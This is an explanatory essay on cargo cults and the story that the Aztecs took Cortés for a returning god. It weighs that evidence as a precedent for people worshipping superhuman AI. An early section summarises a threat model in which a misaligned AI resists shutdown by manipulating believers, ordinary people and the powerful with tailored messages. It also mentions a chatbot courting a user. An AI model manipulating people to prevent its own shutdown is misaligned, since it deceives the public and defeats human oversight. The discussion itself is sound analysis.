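# Cargo cults and newcomers taken for gods: the historical record and what it suggests about superhuman AI

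## What it means to say that people took newcomers for gods

Histories of European expansion contain many stories of local people taking arriving strangers for gods. The Aztecs supposedly saw the Spanish conqueror Hernán Cortés as a returning deity in Mexico in 1519, and Hawaiians supposedly received the British navigator James Cook as a god in 1779. Historians call treating a living person as a god deification, or apotheosis. A second group of stories comes from the southwest Pacific, where twentieth-century villagers marched, danced and raised flags in the hope of obtaining manufactured goods. Observers called these movements cargo cults, a label that first appeared in print in 1945. *Cargo cults* (Lindstrom 2018) describes the typical case as a pursuit of "cargo" through new or revived ritual, which villagers hoped would lead ancestral spirits or other powerful beings to provide it. Cargo,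 or *kago* in the region's Pidgin languages, meant goods and money, and often also the dignity or autonomy that went with them.

Both groups of stories now serve as comparisons for how people may behave towards very capable artificial intelligence.

### The popular claim

In the usual comparison, people meet strangers whose ships, guns or aircraft they cannot explain, conclude that the strangers are more than human, and so worship them and give way to them. According to *Fallen from Heaven* (Griffiths, 2024), a study of the European "god" stories, Western historians of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries accepted this account uncritically and used it to explain why native peoples submitted. The Daily Beast's *The New Religions Obsessed with AI* applies a similar account to AI, citing Arthur C. Clarke's remark that a sufficiently advanced technology cannot be distinguished from magic.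 It suggests that a powerful AI might seem all-knowing and all-powerful, and that people have followed new religions for weaker reasons.

Superhuman AI means an AI system that outperforms the best humans across most intellectual tasks. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) notes that companies such as OpenAI and Meta want to build something of the kind. The argument is that such a system would put everybody in the position of the islanders who met the newcomers, so some people will worship it. It concludes that if the system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers and users did not intend, it can recruit the people who worship it.

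The claim is stronger when it does not depend on ships and guns. McArthur (2023), in *AI Worship as a New Form of Religion*, argued that AI worship was inevitable and would come very soon, because chatbots already shared several traits with gods and prophets. They seem to know more than most people, produce poems and pictures almost instantly, feel no hunger or pain, offer guidance to anyone who asks, and do not die. They can also ask for devotion. In early 2023 the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine told a reporter that it loved him and wanted him to leave his wife, and McArthur points out that such systems are trained on religious texts as well as romances. Unlike a conquistador, a chatbot can talk privately with every potential follower at any hour. If a billion people used chatbots and one in two thousand came to revere them, there would be half a million worshippers, about as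 many as McArthur credits to Scientology.

McArthur worries that an AI may ask its followers to do destructive things, or that they may believe it has asked when it hasn't. Even without a misaligned AI, the companies that own the systems could exploit believers by steering their votes or purchases. A forum post, *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, describes a misaligned AI that can run only in one large data center and whose plans fail if anyone switches it off. Seizing factories or weapons would reveal its intentions, so it builds public opposition to a shutdown. It gives true believers quasi-religious messages, talks to practical people about prosperity, and hints to the powerful that resistance is useless. The post estimates that 25 to 30 percent of people readily take up fanatical beliefs, but it gives no source for the figure and calls the whole scenario very uncertain. The scenario also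 requires a long period in which AI is superb at persuasion but still too weak to take power directly.

McArthur's comparisons are Scientology and the QAnon conspiracy movement, and the forecast might come true even if every story about Cortés and the Aztecs were false. But people who cite Cortés or the cargo cults are offering a precedent, and it supports the worry about recruitment only if people obeyed powerful strangers because they revered them.

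### Four questions

A historian of early North America, Haefeli, in *Of Manitous and Men*, asks whether Native Americans thought the first Europeans were gods or spirits, why they thought so if they did, and how it affected the reception they gave them. The popular claim treats an answer to the first of these as an answer to the last. Four questions keep the matter apart:

1. Did people class the newcomers as spirits or gods?
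2. Did they worship the newcomers themselves?
3. Did they give the newcomers' wealth a sacred origin?
4. Did they obey the newcomers because of it?

Suppose a steamship anchors off an island that no outsider has visited. The islanders believe that the dead live beyond the horizon and come back pale, so they decide that the sailors are dead relatives. But nobody prays to the sailors. The islanders bargain with their dead and scold them after a bad harvest, and they treat the crew the same way. After the ship leaves, they agree that no living person could have made the steel axes it left behind. They conclude that the ancestors made the axes as a gift and that the sailors greedily kept most of the shipment. They now regard the axes as sacred in origin and resent the sailors. A year later the captain returns and orders them to dig a harbor, and they refuse.

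The answers are yes, no, yes and no. On the next island, the people take the sailors for ordinary men but obey them and dig the harbor at once, because the sailors have rifles. The answer to the fourth question is still no there.

The story is invented, but Lindstrom lists the stolen shipment among the recurring beliefs of the Melanesian movements. Followers believed that ancestral spirits were sending goods to their descendants and that Europeans were taking them on the way.

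People can also worship someone without obeying him, and the clearest case comes from Jamaica. Anna Della Subin describes it in her Harvard Divinity School talk *Accidental Deification* (2022). When Haile Selassie was crowned emperor of Ethiopia in 1930, Jamaicans, then under British rule, heard the news on the radio or saw the photographs in *National Geographic*, and several independently concluded that God was alive and was black. The emperor, a devout Orthodox Christian, sent missionaries to convert his worshippers, but they failed. According to The New York Review of Books's review of Subin's book *Accidental Gods*, he asked the Rastafarians in person on a state visit not to worship him, which only strengthened their belief. They reasoned from the Bible that a god would be humble. They were moved by a black sovereign, not by machinery, at a time when white governments ruled most of the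 people they knew.

Worship in British India could have yet another motive, the fear of ghosts. An East India Company captain died of his wounds in 1809, and some thirty years later a missionary found local people offering liquor and cigars at his shrine. People in India had long appeased the ghosts of those who died suddenly, whom they thought trapped and dangerous, and the captain's worshippers feared that his ghost caused sickness and death. Little in this suggests awe at European technology, and because he was dead, worshipping him did not mean taking orders from him.

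### Melanesia, missions and prophets

Cargo cults arose in Melanesia, the islands of the southwest Pacific from New Guinea to Fiji. European colonial rule began there in the second half of the nineteenth century, and most of the colonies became independent between 1970 and 1980. Along with officials and traders came missionaries, who taught, according to a 1959 article in Scientific American, that a Messiah would come and the present order would end. They also preached the brotherhood of man, but according to an anthropologist cited by Lindstrom, many Australians in New Guinea treated villagers as animals or children. This contrast between what missionaries preached and how colonists treated villagers recurs throughout the Melanesian cases.

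Scholars class many of the resulting movements as millenarian, meaning that their followers expect a sudden and total change of the world, usually on the word of a prophet. The term comes from the thousand-year reign of Christ in the Book of Revelation, but it is applied much more widely. The encyclopedia entry *Millenarism* defines these movements by the hope of a total, imminent and final salvation that the faithful will enjoy together on this earth. It groups the cargo cults with the Ghost Dance of the North American Indians and the followers of Sabbatai Zevi, a Jewish mystic who proclaimed himself Messiah in 1648. Later scholars have loosened the definition. CenSAMM's *Millenarianism, Millennialism, Chiliasm, and Millenarism* (2021) includes movements that look for salvation in heaven, and secular ones too, such as groups that wait for rescue by extraterrestrials.

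In a cargo cult, a prophet is a local leader who claims to have messages from spirits, ancestors or some absent figure. Peter Worsley, who surveyed more than sixty Melanesian movements in 1957, argued that such messages let a leader speak with an authority beyond that of any one clan's gods, and so unite villages that had been enemies. The supposed sender was absent and could not contradict the prophet. The prophet's role complicates the popular claim that people took newcomers for gods, because that claim involves only the villagers and the newcomers. A village might believe its ancestors had made the cargo, obey a prophet to get it, and regard the Europeans as thieves.

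### Problems with the evidence

The newcomers wrote most of the early accounts, and few of them understood what the people in front of them were saying. On October 14, 1492, two days after landfall, Christopher Columbus recorded in his diary that "we understood that they asked us if we had come from heaven," though he did not know a word of their language. He soon treated this as certain and reported the same belief among every people he met, while regretting that neither side could understand the other. Later writers repeated the claim partly because it made the conquest look foreordained. The people who wrote the stories down may also have shaped who appears in them. Only 10 of the 86 names in Subin's index of accidental gods are women, and Subin suggests this is partly because so many of the storytellers were Christians for whom God was male.

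The accounts that local people did leave often date from a generation after the event. Griffiths finds no evidence of deification in the sources that date from the Spaniards' arrival in Mexico or the Andes. The stories that identify Cortés with the god Quetzalcoatl, and Francisco Pizarro, the conqueror of Peru, with the god Viracocha, reflect a later view. Such accounts are mostly evidence of how people explained a catastrophe to themselves afterwards. Griffiths traces the tradition to both native and European ideas, rather than treating it as simply a European invention, and there are records of native people flatly rejecting what Europeans claimed about themselves. Griffiths also observes that by the early seventeenth century some peoples on the North American coast had known Europeans for decades, so a voyager who took their behavior for astonishment at a first meeting may have been mistaken.

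A third weakness is that the record tends to leave out communities where no movement formed. Officials reported disturbances and anthropologists went to study them, but a village that traded for some axes and went back to its gardens gave them little to write about. One scholar counted 185 Melanesian movements, but to estimate how likely a movement was, we would also need the number of communities that met the same ships and missionaries and formed none. The entry on *Millenarism* does compare places where movements arose, nearly arose and failed to arise under similar strains. It concludes that contact with powerful strangers was not enough to produce a movement, and that a good deal depended on accident: whether a persuasive leader was at hand, whether a crisis struck, and how the authorities reacted.

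An audience member at Subin's talk said that people in China and Japan, whose governments confined Europeans to small areas, never saw them as gods. Subin answered with General Douglas MacArthur, who governed Japan after its defeat in 1945 and received a great many letters and offerings, some of which addressed him as divine. This is a fair counterexample to "never", but it gives little support to the popular claim. Japan had just fought a war with its own aircraft carriers, and its people had little need of a supernatural explanation for American engineering. According to Subin, MacArthur briefly took the place of an emperor who had to give up his status as a living god.

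### The word "god"

Even an honest witness with a good interpreter had to put what people said into a European language, and the word "god" carried Christian assumptions. A sixteenth-century Spaniard believed in one God, who made the world and was entirely separate from human beings. In much of the world, people drew no such line, and ancestors, spirits, kings and holders of ritual office could all share in one kind of power, in different degrees. The New York Review of Books points out that the terms people across the Americas, Asia and the Pacific applied to Europeans were often terms they also used for their own rulers. Europeans had once held similar ideas. Greeks and Romans deified men, and the emperor Vespasian reportedly joked on his deathbed that he was becoming a god.

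The Nahuatl word *teotl* in Mexico and the Hawaiian *akua* are both hard to translate as "god", and so are words elsewhere. In the North American northeast, people variously took Europeans for shamans, the returning dead and *manitou*, or powerful spirits. Griffiths argues that they saw the great ships as signs of extraordinary power, but not of divinity. He says many peoples saw the strangers as "more-than-human", a term that fits many visitors whom their hosts traded with, feared, quarreled with and in some cases killed.

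## Cortés in Mexico, 1519 to the 1580s: the alliances and the story of the returning god

In 1519 the Mexica, whom most English speakers call the Aztecs, dominated central Mexico from Tenochtitlan, an island city in a lake where Mexico City now stands. They and most of their subjects were Nahuas, or speakers of Nahuatl, but the subjects lived in separate city-states that paid tribute because the Mexica could beat them in war. Two years later the city fell to Hernán Cortés, who had marched inland with about three hundred Spaniards. In Cortés's own account of the war, the number of people in Mexico who wanted the Mexica beaten matters more than the famous explanation for his victory. That explanation is that the emperor Moctezuma took him for Quetzalcoatl, a god who had gone away to the east and promised to return, and so could not bring himself to resist.

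### The war and the allies

Cortés had sailed from Cuba in defiance of its governor, so he needed a success that would excuse him. In the *Second Letter of Hernando Cortés to Charles V*, dated October 30, 1520, he told the Spanish king that he had left the coastal district of Cempoala on August 16, 1519 with 300 foot soldiers and 15 horsemen. Another 150 men stayed at Vera Cruz, the town he had founded, and he ran his ships aground so that nobody could go home.

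Cortés's first allies were the people of Cempoala, who told him that Moctezuma had recently conquered them and took their sons for sacrifice. Camilla Townsend (2003), in *Burying the White Gods*, probably the best-known attack on the god story, points out that the lord of Cempoala approached the Spaniards first. When subjects of Moctezuma offered to lead Cortés to Tenochtitlan through friendly territory, the Cempoalans warned him that this was a trap and recommended the road through Tlaxcala, an independent Nahua state at war with the Mexica. On the frontier the Spaniards passed a dry-stone wall about nine feet high and twenty feet thick, which the people of the valley had built against the Tlaxcalans.

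The Tlaxcalans fought at first. The Florentine Codex, an encyclopedia of Nahua life that the Franciscan friar Bernardino de Sahagún compiled with Nahua assistants, gives a Nahua version of what happened next. Its twelfth book covers the conquest, with Nahuatl in one column and a freer Spanish version in the other. In James Lockhart's translation, *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 10*, the Otomis, a people living in Tlaxcalan territory, attack the Spaniards, and the Spaniards annihilate them. The Tlaxcalan rulers then reason in council that the Otomis were great warriors, that the Spaniards had destroyed them in no time at all, and that somebody had to think of the common people. They decide to submit and make friends, and they go out with turkeys, eggs and tortillas to greet the strangers as "our lords".

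Cortés gave the same explanation from the other side. He wrote that he had burned more than ten villages, one of them with over 3,000 houses, and that the Tlaxcalans preferred becoming vassals to losing their homes and families. Townsend found similar reasoning in the history by Diego Durán, a Dominican friar who grew up in Mexico speaking Nahuatl. Durán recorded a Tlaxcalan's plea to have pity on the children, the old and the orphans, who would die because the nobles wanted to fight. A conqueror, Nahua scribes and a friar who sympathized with the Nahuas all agree here, and little evidence about this war is stronger. The Tlaxcalans already had one enemy they could not defeat, the Mexica, and could not risk a second. Making peace with Cortés also let them turn him against the Mexica.

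Moctezuma sent six Mexica lords with about two hundred attendants to the Spanish camp at Tlaxcala, according to a passage of Cortés's letter that Nancy Fitch (2004) reprints as *Moctezuma Sends Gold to the Spaniards*. They offered a yearly tribute of gold, silver, jewels, slaves and cloth if Cortés would stay out of Moctezuma's lands. He went on anyway, through the city of Cholula, where his men carried out a massacre, and entered Tenochtitlan on November 8, 1519.

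Events inside the city are harder to establish. Cortés told the king that he arrested Moctezuma within a week and ruled through him for months. Townsend, following the historian Francis Brooks, thinks the arrest came only in April 1520, when a larger Spanish force under Pánfilo de Narváez landed to seize Cortés. In the months before then, Cortés sent nobody word of the triumph he later claimed, although his men could build ships. His account also describes Moctezuma sometimes as a prisoner and sometimes as a ruler in control. One of his captains, Andrés de Tapia, remembered that no Spaniard went more than a musket shot from quarters without permission, which would be odd if the Spanish controlled the city. The date matters because the docile, captive emperor is a main piece of evidence for the idea that awe had paralyzed the Mexica.

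Cortés hurried to the coast and won over Narváez's men. Meanwhile, the Spaniards in the capital attacked warriors dancing at a religious festival, and the city revolted. In mid-1520 its people drove the Spaniards out, killing between four and six hundred of them and at least a thousand Tlaxcalans on the causeways.

Anyone who had been following Cortés as a god had good reason to reconsider at this point, but the Tlaxcalans took him back in. Townsend's explanation is that his allies could see more ships arriving: seven in mid-1520, with men and supplies, and three more early in 1521. Cortés also attacked villages that held out and favored those that submitted, while the Mexica could offer only a year's relief from tribute. When he reviewed his troops on April 28, 1521, he counted 86 horsemen, 118 crossbowmen and harquebusiers (men with early long guns) and about 700 other foot soldiers. These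 roughly 900 Spaniards faced a city that Townsend puts at a quarter of a million people. That disparity is why the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo could cite Cortés as a precedent for a small group taking over a much larger society.

The 900 fought alongside allies, whom historians usually number in the tens of thousands at the siege. Cortés admitted that the defenders fled at the sight of these allies, though he added that without the Spaniards the defenders would have had nothing to fear. The allies continued to decide for themselves whether to fight, and many went home after the Mexica captured and sacrificed about forty Spaniards. The usual story is that they came back because Mexica priests had predicted a victory within eight days and it did not happen. Townsend notes that just before describing their return, Cortés mentioned the arrival of another ship with gunpowder and crossbows.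 Cuauhtemoc, the last emperor, surrendered in August 1521.

### Technology, disease and politics

Townsend rejects the god story but argues that technology was central to the war. Nahua archers could shoot six times as fast as a man with a harquebus, but their arrows did little against metal armor, while shot and crossbow bolts went through cotton armor. Three horses could turn a losing battle. She also counts ships, navigation instruments and printing presses, which let the Spaniards replace their losses and know something about where they were and who might come next. In the summer of 1520, a year before Tenochtitlan fell, the painter Albrecht Dürer admired Mexican goldwork and featherwork at an exhibition in Brussels, while the Mexica had not yet settled on a name for the people who had taken it there.

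She insists that none of this implies a difference in intelligence. Drawing on Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, she argues that the wild plants of the Near East made full-time farming worthwhile thousands of years before anyone had bred useful maize, so Eurasian societies had a long head start in everything that follows from settled life.

Townsend also argues that the Mexica saw the gap almost at once and reasoned about it, which bears on the question of awe. After the first sighting of a Spanish ship in 1517, Moctezuma put a watch on the coast. When Cortés landed, Moctezuma sent painters to record the numbers of men, horses and boats, and messengers later reported every stage of the march. Townsend thinks he let the Spaniards into the city because he had learned that they won in the open field. Heavy losses on the outskirts of his capital would have shown his subjects that the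 Mexica could no longer protect or punish anybody, and the Otomis, the Tlaxcalans and others would have risen. Two Spanish chroniclers gave much the same reason, so the explanation does not rest only on her reading of his actions.

The evidence from the siege is better. Mexica warriors made extra-long spears to bring down horsemen and learned to zigzag their canoes so that gunners could not aim. They forced captured crossbowmen to shoot for them or teach them, without success. When they took a cannon they had no powder for, they sank it in the lake. The Spaniards built a catapult, which Cortés hoped would terrify the city. The account in the Florentine Codex shows little awe of it. The stone drops behind the marketplace, and the Spaniards then stand around jabbing their fingers in each other's faces.

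Other historians give more weight to politics or disease. Felipe Fernández-Armesto denies that better equipment explains the conquest at all, and one scholar whom Townsend criticizes imagined that a luckier Cuauhtemoc might have modernized Mexico as the Meiji emperors did Japan. Townsend, relying on the military historian Ross Hassig, says the question of disease may be moot because smallpox struck the Spaniards' allies as well as the Mexica. This is a little hasty, because the Mexica were the ones trapped in a besieged city, and smallpox had killed Moctezuma's successor within months of his taking power.

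Politics and technology explain different decisions by Cortés's allies in Cempoala and Tlaxcala, and neither alliance requires the story of a returning god. The lord of Cempoala approached Cortés because of an old grievance, before the Spaniards had won their battles inland, and steel weapons had little to do with his decision. The Tlaxcalans made peace after the Spaniards had defeated them with steel weapons, and hatred of the Mexica kept them loyal when the Spaniards were in flight.

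### The speech in Cortés's letter

Cortés's letters are the only documents that a participant certainly wrote during the conquest, and he never wrote in them that people took him for a god. He did report a speech that Moctezuma supposedly gave on the evening the Spaniards arrived, which Fitch's *Cortes on Meeting Moctezuma* reprints in English. In it, Moctezuma said his people were descended from foreigners whom a great lord had led into the country. The lord went home, and when he came back much later, his people had married local women and built towns, and they did not want to leave or obey him. He left again, and Moctezuma's people had always heard that his descendants would come to conquer the land. Since the Spaniards came from the direction of the sunrise, Moctezuma said that the king who had sent them must be the rightful sovereign and that he would obey this king.

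Moctezuma does offer obedience in the speech, but the lord he describes is a human prince with a claim by descent. The heir is Charles V, and Cortés is only an envoy. Moctezuma then raises the subject of gods himself, saying his enemies have told Cortés that his houses have walls of gold and that he is a god or claims to be one. He opens his robes, pinches his arms and says that he is flesh and bone like the Spaniards. Townsend takes this as a courtly way of telling them that he did not think they were gods either. This reading is ingenious, but nobody can check it, because Cortés may have made the scene up.

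Cortés had a strong motive to invent a surrender. Charles could lawfully annex only territory that came to him voluntarily or through a just war. If Moctezuma had sworn allegiance in November 1519, then the people who rose up the next year were rebels, and Cortés was putting down a revolt. Bartolomé de las Casas, a Dominican and a fierce critic of the conquest, called the claim a lie in a work that was not published until 1968. Townsend does not think Cortés invented everything. The speech has the style of formal Nahuatl oratory, and it includes a history of migration and exiled kings that the Spaniards could hardly have known so early. She and Matthew Restall, who published a book on the meeting in 2018, think Cortés took polite formulas literally or pretended to. Andrea Martínez Baracs (2021), in a review of *How Did the "White" God Come to Mexico?*, compares these formulas to the Mexican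 custom of inviting a visitor into "your humble house", which is not an offer to give the house away.

### How the god entered the story

The returning figure became a god gradually, over successive texts. In the first three Spanish accounts of Aztec history, from the 1530s, two would-be kings fight and one leads his followers away. He is mortal, and none of the three writers calls him Quetzalcoatl. Spanish writers gave him that name in the 1540s. Toribio de Benavente, a Franciscan who reached Mexico in 1524 and went by the Nahuatl name Motolinía, finished a history around 1541 in which Quetzalcoatl is a man who became a god after he went away. When people saw Cortés's white sails, Motolinía wrote, they said that their god was coming and bringing his temples by sea. He seems to have remembered that all the Spaniards were supposed to be gods, because he added that after the landing people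 decided there were many gods.

The story first appeared in print in 1552, in a history of the conquest by Francisco López de Gómara, who had been chaplain to the elderly Cortés but had never been to Mexico. Gómara, as quoted by Martínez Baracs, wrote that people said of the ships that the god Quetzalcoatl was coming with his temples on his back. Motolinía gives such a similar detail that the two accounts probably share a source.

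Sahagún's assistants interviewed old men in the 1550s, and the resulting Florentine Codex contains the full story of a god who left by the eastern sea and promised to return, and an emperor who recognized him in Cortés. Diana Magaloni Kerpel, in *Powerful Words and Eloquent Images*, dates the final version of the codex to 1575–1577. The first Nahua author to combine all these elements on his own account wrote the *Anales de Cuauhtitlan*, a collection of local histories, around 1570. Durán, writing around 1581, included the story rather awkwardly. After him, the historian Fernando de Alva Ixtlilxochitl, a descendant of the kings of Texcoco, added to it throughout his career. In his early work the exiled hero doesn't promise to return, a later fragment adds the promise and the right year, and his last book opens with a chapter on Quetzalcoatl as a sinless sage. Quetzalcoatl's white skin was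 also a late addition. Las Casas mentioned a European look, and Ixtlilxochitl and others added the beard and curly hair.

Susan Gillespie did the basic work on this chronology in *The Aztec Kings* (1989), where she went through every sixteenth-century text that mentions Quetzalcoatl. Books and temples from before the conquest show him as a feathered serpent who moved between earth and sky and could be the wind, and his name was also a priestly title. The ritual calendar tied him to years called One Reed, including 1519. But Gillespie found no pre-conquest myth of his leaving and coming back, and no complete version of the Cortés story before Sahagún edited his codex in the 1560s. Townsend writes that Gillespie has proven this, which is true of the texts. The texts are good evidence of what people said to each other in 1519, but not proof, because only sixteen books survive from before the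 conquest and none of them comes from Tenochtitlan, where the Spaniards burned the most.

The Florentine Codex conflicts with the famous story that Cortés happened to land in the god's own year, One Reed. In Lockhart's translation, *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 02*, Moctezuma's stewards row out in 1518 to meet Juan de Grijalva's earlier expedition and think that Quetzalcoatl has come. In his translation of chapter 3, the ships reappear at the end of Thirteen Rabbit, the year before One Reed.

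The Spanish column also describes more worship than the Nahuatl one beside it. In the Nahuatl, the stewards who reach Grijalva's ships make what Lockhart translates as the "earth-eating gesture". In the Spanish, they kiss the prows of their canoes as a sign of worship. Cortés saw what looks like the Nahuatl gesture when he entered Tenochtitlan, and he called it a common salutation. About a thousand nobles each put a hand to the ground and kissed it, and then Moctezuma and his attendants did too. In chapter 4, Moctezuma tells his envoys to go to "our lord the god". Sahagún's Spanish has them "worship" there, but the Nahuatl verb can mean either praying or speaking politely, and Lockhart notes that in the next chapter it clearly means speaking politely.

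The old men whom the assistants interviewed were also in no position to know. They had probably been young warriors in 1520, and Moctezuma's closest advisers, who were older, died in the war. Lockhart observed that Book Twelve reads like a fable with comets and omens up to the festival massacre, and like a precise record of battles, streets and weapons after it. The god story is in the first part. The omens do not appear independently in other Nahuatl sources, and Fernández-Armesto found that they closely match stories in Greek and Latin books that Sahagún's students could read.

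Events at Cholula also count against the story of the returning god. Quetzalcoatl was much more important there than in Tenochtitlan, yet Townsend points out that Cholula was the only city to mount a concerted attack on Cortés as he marched to the capital. Whether it did so is disputed. Cortés wrote, in the letter excerpted in Fitch (2004) as *Moctezuma Asks Spaniards to Stay Put*, that he had uncovered a plot there and that the city's leaders blamed Moctezuma. In Lockhart's translation of chapter 11, the Tlaxcalans, who hated the Cholulans, persuade the Spaniards to kill them by treachery. If that version is right, Cholula was a victim and did not resist. Neither version has the Cholulans, who knew Quetzalcoatl best, receiving Cortés as their god.

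Not everyone accepts this case. Miguel León-Portilla, who brought the Nahua accounts of the conquest to a wide public, defended the older view in 1974, and Martínez Baracs summarizes his evidence. It includes annals that Nahuas of Tlatelolco, the neighboring city on the same island, wrote in their own language. In these annals Moctezuma's envoys give Cortés two suns of precious metal, one yellow and one white, perform human sacrifices before the Spaniards and offer them blood in an eagle vessel. This suggests that the envoys took the Spaniards for gods, or wanted to find out whether they were. The manuscript carries the date 1528, which would make it by far the earliest Nahua account, but Lockhart places it in the 1540s because Nahuas had not learned to write their language in the alphabet by 1528. Even on his dating, it is older than Gómara's book. It does not mention Cortés as Quetzalcoatl,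 so it supports only the weaker claim that the envoys may have taken the Spaniards for gods.

The most radical version of the opposite case comes from Stefan Heep, a freelance German scholar of religion, in the short book that Martínez Baracs reviewed. He argues that the human Quetzalcoatl, a priest-king who fasted, sinned, repented and opposed human sacrifice, is a Christianized version of a god of wind and war. In his account, Franciscans and the surviving Mexica nobility created this figure together, the friars to give Mexico a Christian past and the nobles to dignify their lineage under the new rulers. Martínez Baracs replies that everyone has always known the sources carry a Christian imprint, and that Heep relies on only five of them. She also objects that he dismisses Sahagún's informants as ignorant young converts but uses the codex throughout. She asks whether it is really unthinkable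 that Nahuas in some places at first took such strange invaders for a different kind of being, even gods. That is conceivable, but it would have been a passing thought among some people on the coast and would not explain the fall of an empire.

### Why both sides wanted the story

If the story was late, somebody must have found it useful, and the Spaniards are the most obvious of several candidates. In Mexico News Daily's interview *Did the Mexica consider Hernán Cortés a god?*, Subin said that the Quetzalcoatl tale let chroniclers present Moctezuma as a man who gave up his throne willingly because he believed its owner had returned. Like the story about Columbus, it also made the outcome look foreordained, since the natives had apparently been waiting for the Christians. Subin argues that such stories served to make conquest legitimate well beyond Mexico. She also notes that later storytellers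 left out the Africans who came with Cortés, although Nahuas called them "soiled gods" in the same passage of the Florentine Codex. Black gods did not fit a legend in which the natives recognized the natural superiority of white men.

The friars also had a personal stake in the story of the returning god. Restall (2016), in *Moses, Caesar, Hero, Anti-hero*, describes how Cortés supported the first twelve Franciscans in Mexico, many of them millenarians who believed that converting the Indians would prepare for the return of Christ. They portrayed him as a new Moses, and a story in which his arrival was expected suited that role. The priests also had a theory that a Christian saint had visited the New World long before. In later versions of the story, Quetzalcoatl closely resembles such a saint, a peaceful man whom devil-worshippers drive into exile.

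Townsend explains well why the Nahuas would have told this story. Sahagún's assistants were sons and grandsons of priests and nobles, whose job had been to read the signs. Their families had failed to foresee the greatest disaster in their history, and people remembered the failure. In a scene from Durán's *Historia de las Indias de la Nueva España*, Moctezuma asks the king of Texcoco about a new sign in the sky. The king replies that the sign is an old one and that Moctezuma's astrologers and diviners have been very negligent. In another scene, Moctezuma calls the seers deceivers and tricksters. He may never have said so, but somebody was still angry at the seers decades later. A story in which the omens did appear, and the truth was so terrible that it paralyzed the emperor, put the blame on fate instead of the seers. The assistants also came mostly from Tlatelolco, which the Mexica of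 Tenochtitlan had conquered, and they may have enjoyed describing the panic at Moctezuma's court.

The Tlaxcalans had chosen the winning side, but Restall shows that their writers later replaced the bargain of 1519 with a religious scene. In the history that Diego Muñoz Camargo finished in 1592, Cortés preaches to the four lords of Tlaxcala, who accept Christianity and persuade their subjects to attend a mass baptism. Restall thinks this event is probably a mixture of invention and folk history. In seventy years, the descendants of the people who had made a hard decision about burned villages had turned it into a story of sudden faith. Other Tlaxcalans remembered Cortés less piously. Subin describes a pageant they staged in 1539, in which Cortés appeared as the sultan of an infidel army, lost the battle and had to accept baptism.

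### What *teotl* meant

Whether or not the Quetzalcoatl legend is true, Nahuas did call the Spaniards *teotl* (plural *teteo*), which the Spaniards heard as *teul* and translated as "god". Several conquistadors reported this, Sahagún's assistants took it for granted, and the word appears in the Tlatelolco annals.

Townsend starts with the problem of what else the Nahuas could have called the Spaniards. Nahuas identified a person by city-state or social role, and the newcomers had neither. "Spaniard" and "Indian" meant nothing yet, so the Florentine Codex describes Malinche, the Nahua woman who interpreted for Cortés, as a woman who was "one of us people here". *Teotl* was available, and it had a wider meaning than the Spanish *dios*. The scholar Louise Burkhart describes it as a single sacred principle, harmful as well as good, which could show itself in ritual objects, in images and in people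 who impersonated a deity. The conquistador Bernal Díaz first translated the word as "god" or "demon" but later left out "demon".

A story Bernal Díaz told as a joke shows what the Spaniards understood by the word *teul* at the time. Some of their new allies wanted help against Mexica troops in a nearby town. Cortés sent them Heredia, an old Basque musketeer with a scarred face, a huge beard, one blind eye and a lame leg, who went off through the forest firing into the air. The local chiefs sent word ahead that they were bringing a *teul* to kill the Mexica. If Cortés had thought the word meant a glorious being from heaven, he would surely have sent a more impressive-looking man. The joke makes sense if a *teotl* could be a frightening creature with dangerous powers, or a man who played one. The story also shows that the allies wanted to use Cortés against the Mexica.

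The strongest evidence that Moctezuma thought the Spaniards were gods is in chapter 8 of Book Twelve. The passage is in the Nahuatl text, so Sahagún's Spanish translation did not introduce the idea. In Lockhart's English translation, Moctezuma "took them for gods, considered them gods, worshipped them as gods", and so sent captives in case they wanted to drink blood. His envoys sprinkled blood on the food, and the Spaniards were sick to their stomachs. Yet in the same chapter he also sent sorcerers and witches to cast spells that would make the Spaniards fall ill, die or turn back. Townsend argues that this makes no sense if *teotl* meant what a Spaniard meant by "god", since sorcerers worked against human enemies. The spells failed, and the sorcerers reported that they were no match for the strangers.

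In chapter 13, Moctezuma sends a second party of sorcerers. In Lockhart's translation, they never reach the Spaniards, because a man who seems to be drunk blocks the road and shouts at them. They address him humbly and hastily build him an earthen platform with a straw seat, and then he shows them a vision of Tenochtitlan in flames. They conclude that he was Tezcatlipoca, one of the great Nahua gods. The episode is certainly legend, but the people who wrote it down knew how one behaves towards a god, and they did not describe the sorcerers' dealings with the Spaniards that way.

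Townsend's other evidence is that *teotl* was replaced once the Spaniards had a definite place in Nahua politics. After the defeat, texts that had called the Spaniards *teotl* call first Cortés and then the viceroy *tlatoani*, the ordinary word for a king. When the Spaniards demand all their gold back, the defeated leaders call them "our lords", meaning overlords on earth. One leading priest loses his temper, addresses Cortés as *teotl* and refuses to pay. Cuauhtemoc calms him and goes back to "lord". In that exchange, the supposedly divine title accompanies defiance rather than submission. The pattern isn't entirely consistent, since warriors in the Florentine Codex also describe Cuauhtemoc as going to give himself up to the "gods".

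Motolinía gave a more mundane explanation for why the word *teul* lasted. Some villagers at first took horse and rider for one creature but saw their mistake within days. They kept saying *teul* because the Spaniards were introducing themselves that way. After the conquest the Spaniards had the Nahuas call them Christians instead, and Motolinía noted with scorn that some of his countrymen complained about losing the better title.

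Molly Bassett, in *Meeting the Gods*, a chapter of her study of Aztec gods, thinks this kind of account discards too much. She does not try to settle whether the Quetzalcoatl myth is older than the conquest. She argues that *teotl* was a well-defined religious term, that Nahuas did at first apply it to the Spaniards, and that scholars who take it to mean "god" and then explain it away are still arguing with a European idea. She looks at the presents Moctezuma sends Cortés in Lockhart's chapter 4. They are the complete costumes of several deities, two sets for Quetzalcoatl, one for Tezcatlipoca and one for the lord of Tlalocan, with turquoise masks, feather headdresses and golden bells. The text calls them the belongings of gods. A man who wore them could become a *teixiptla*, the living embodiment of a deity, and such an embodiment could be sacrificed. In Lockhart's translation of chapter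 5, the envoys do dress Cortés in the costume. In Bassett's reading, both sides saw what they wanted to see in the exchange: the Spaniards saw natives honoring Cortés as a god, and the Mexica saw a man whom they might turn into one and kill.

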